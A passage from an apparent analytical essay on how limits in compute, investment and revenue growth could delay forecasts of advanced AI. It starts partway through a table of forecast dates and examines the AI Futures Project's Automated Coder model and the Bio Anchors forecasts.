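| 2029 | Full range of human abilities (Hassabis, from late 2028) | Outside investors might not supply enough new money; revenue could keep tripling only if AI did much of office workers' work itself |
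| 2030–2032 | Automated Coder (Lifland); general AI (Metaculus) | Chip factories ordered in 2027 might only now relieve a shortage |
| 2033 or later | Expert-level AI (LEAP) | Revenue that tripled every year would exceed today's world output; Anthropic's capital would exceed today's world wealth |

Most of the limits that could soon constrain growth fall between late 2027 and 2029, the same years as the earliest forecasts. A slowdown then would delay those forecasts less than later ones. If progress fell to half speed at the start of 2028, the time remaining until each forecast date would double. OpenAI's goal of March 2028 would slip by two or three months, and Kokotajlo's date by a year, to the end of 2029. A forecast of November 2030 would move to September 2033, and one of 2050 to the early 2070s.

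A simple model from AI Futures Project gives a similar answer for Automated Coder. It starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI already doubles the speed of software engineers. The gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and Automated Coder arrives when engineers work 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × ln(19)/ln(2) ≈ 21 months,

or until May 2028 when counted from August 2026. If the growth rate halved in January 2028, the date would slip only to October.

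### Forecasts that already include a slowdown

Some forecasters have already allowed for slower growth, so these delays shouldn't be added to every forecast. In the AI Futures Project's model, growth in compute and human labor slows over time, according to a reply on its blog. *My AI Opinions*, which gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs by 2034, lists a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 among the reasons AI might take longer.

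A simple extension of METR's trend doesn't allow for slower growth, so it needs the full adjustment. Metaculus and LEAP combine the views of many people, who may have made different assumptions about investment. Companies presumably based their goals on their own plans for chips and money, so those goals would be at risk only if the plans failed.

The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. One of its three methods for predicting when Automated Coder will arrive extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which the project's median estimates had growing five- to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown at a rate of about 2.4-fold a year since July. At that rate, reaching a given level of revenue would take about twice as long as at sixfold growth. The project gives more weight to how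 much AI speeds up coding, but the slower revenue growth should already be pushing its forecast later.

Older forecasts show how much such growth rates matter. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated that companies would have enough compute for AGI in the 2050s, and Tom Davidson later moved the date to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that both expected effective compute (compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, and Davidson's model gives 2030 with the correct rate. They predicted spending fairly well. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year rather than the roughly 1.3-fold they expected.

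Compute itself contributed a factor of 3.6 to that 10.7-fold growth. If compute only doubled each year and algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, and progress would be about a quarter slower. But if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, effective compute would grow only 3.6-fold a year, the rate that once led Davidson to expect AGI in 2043.
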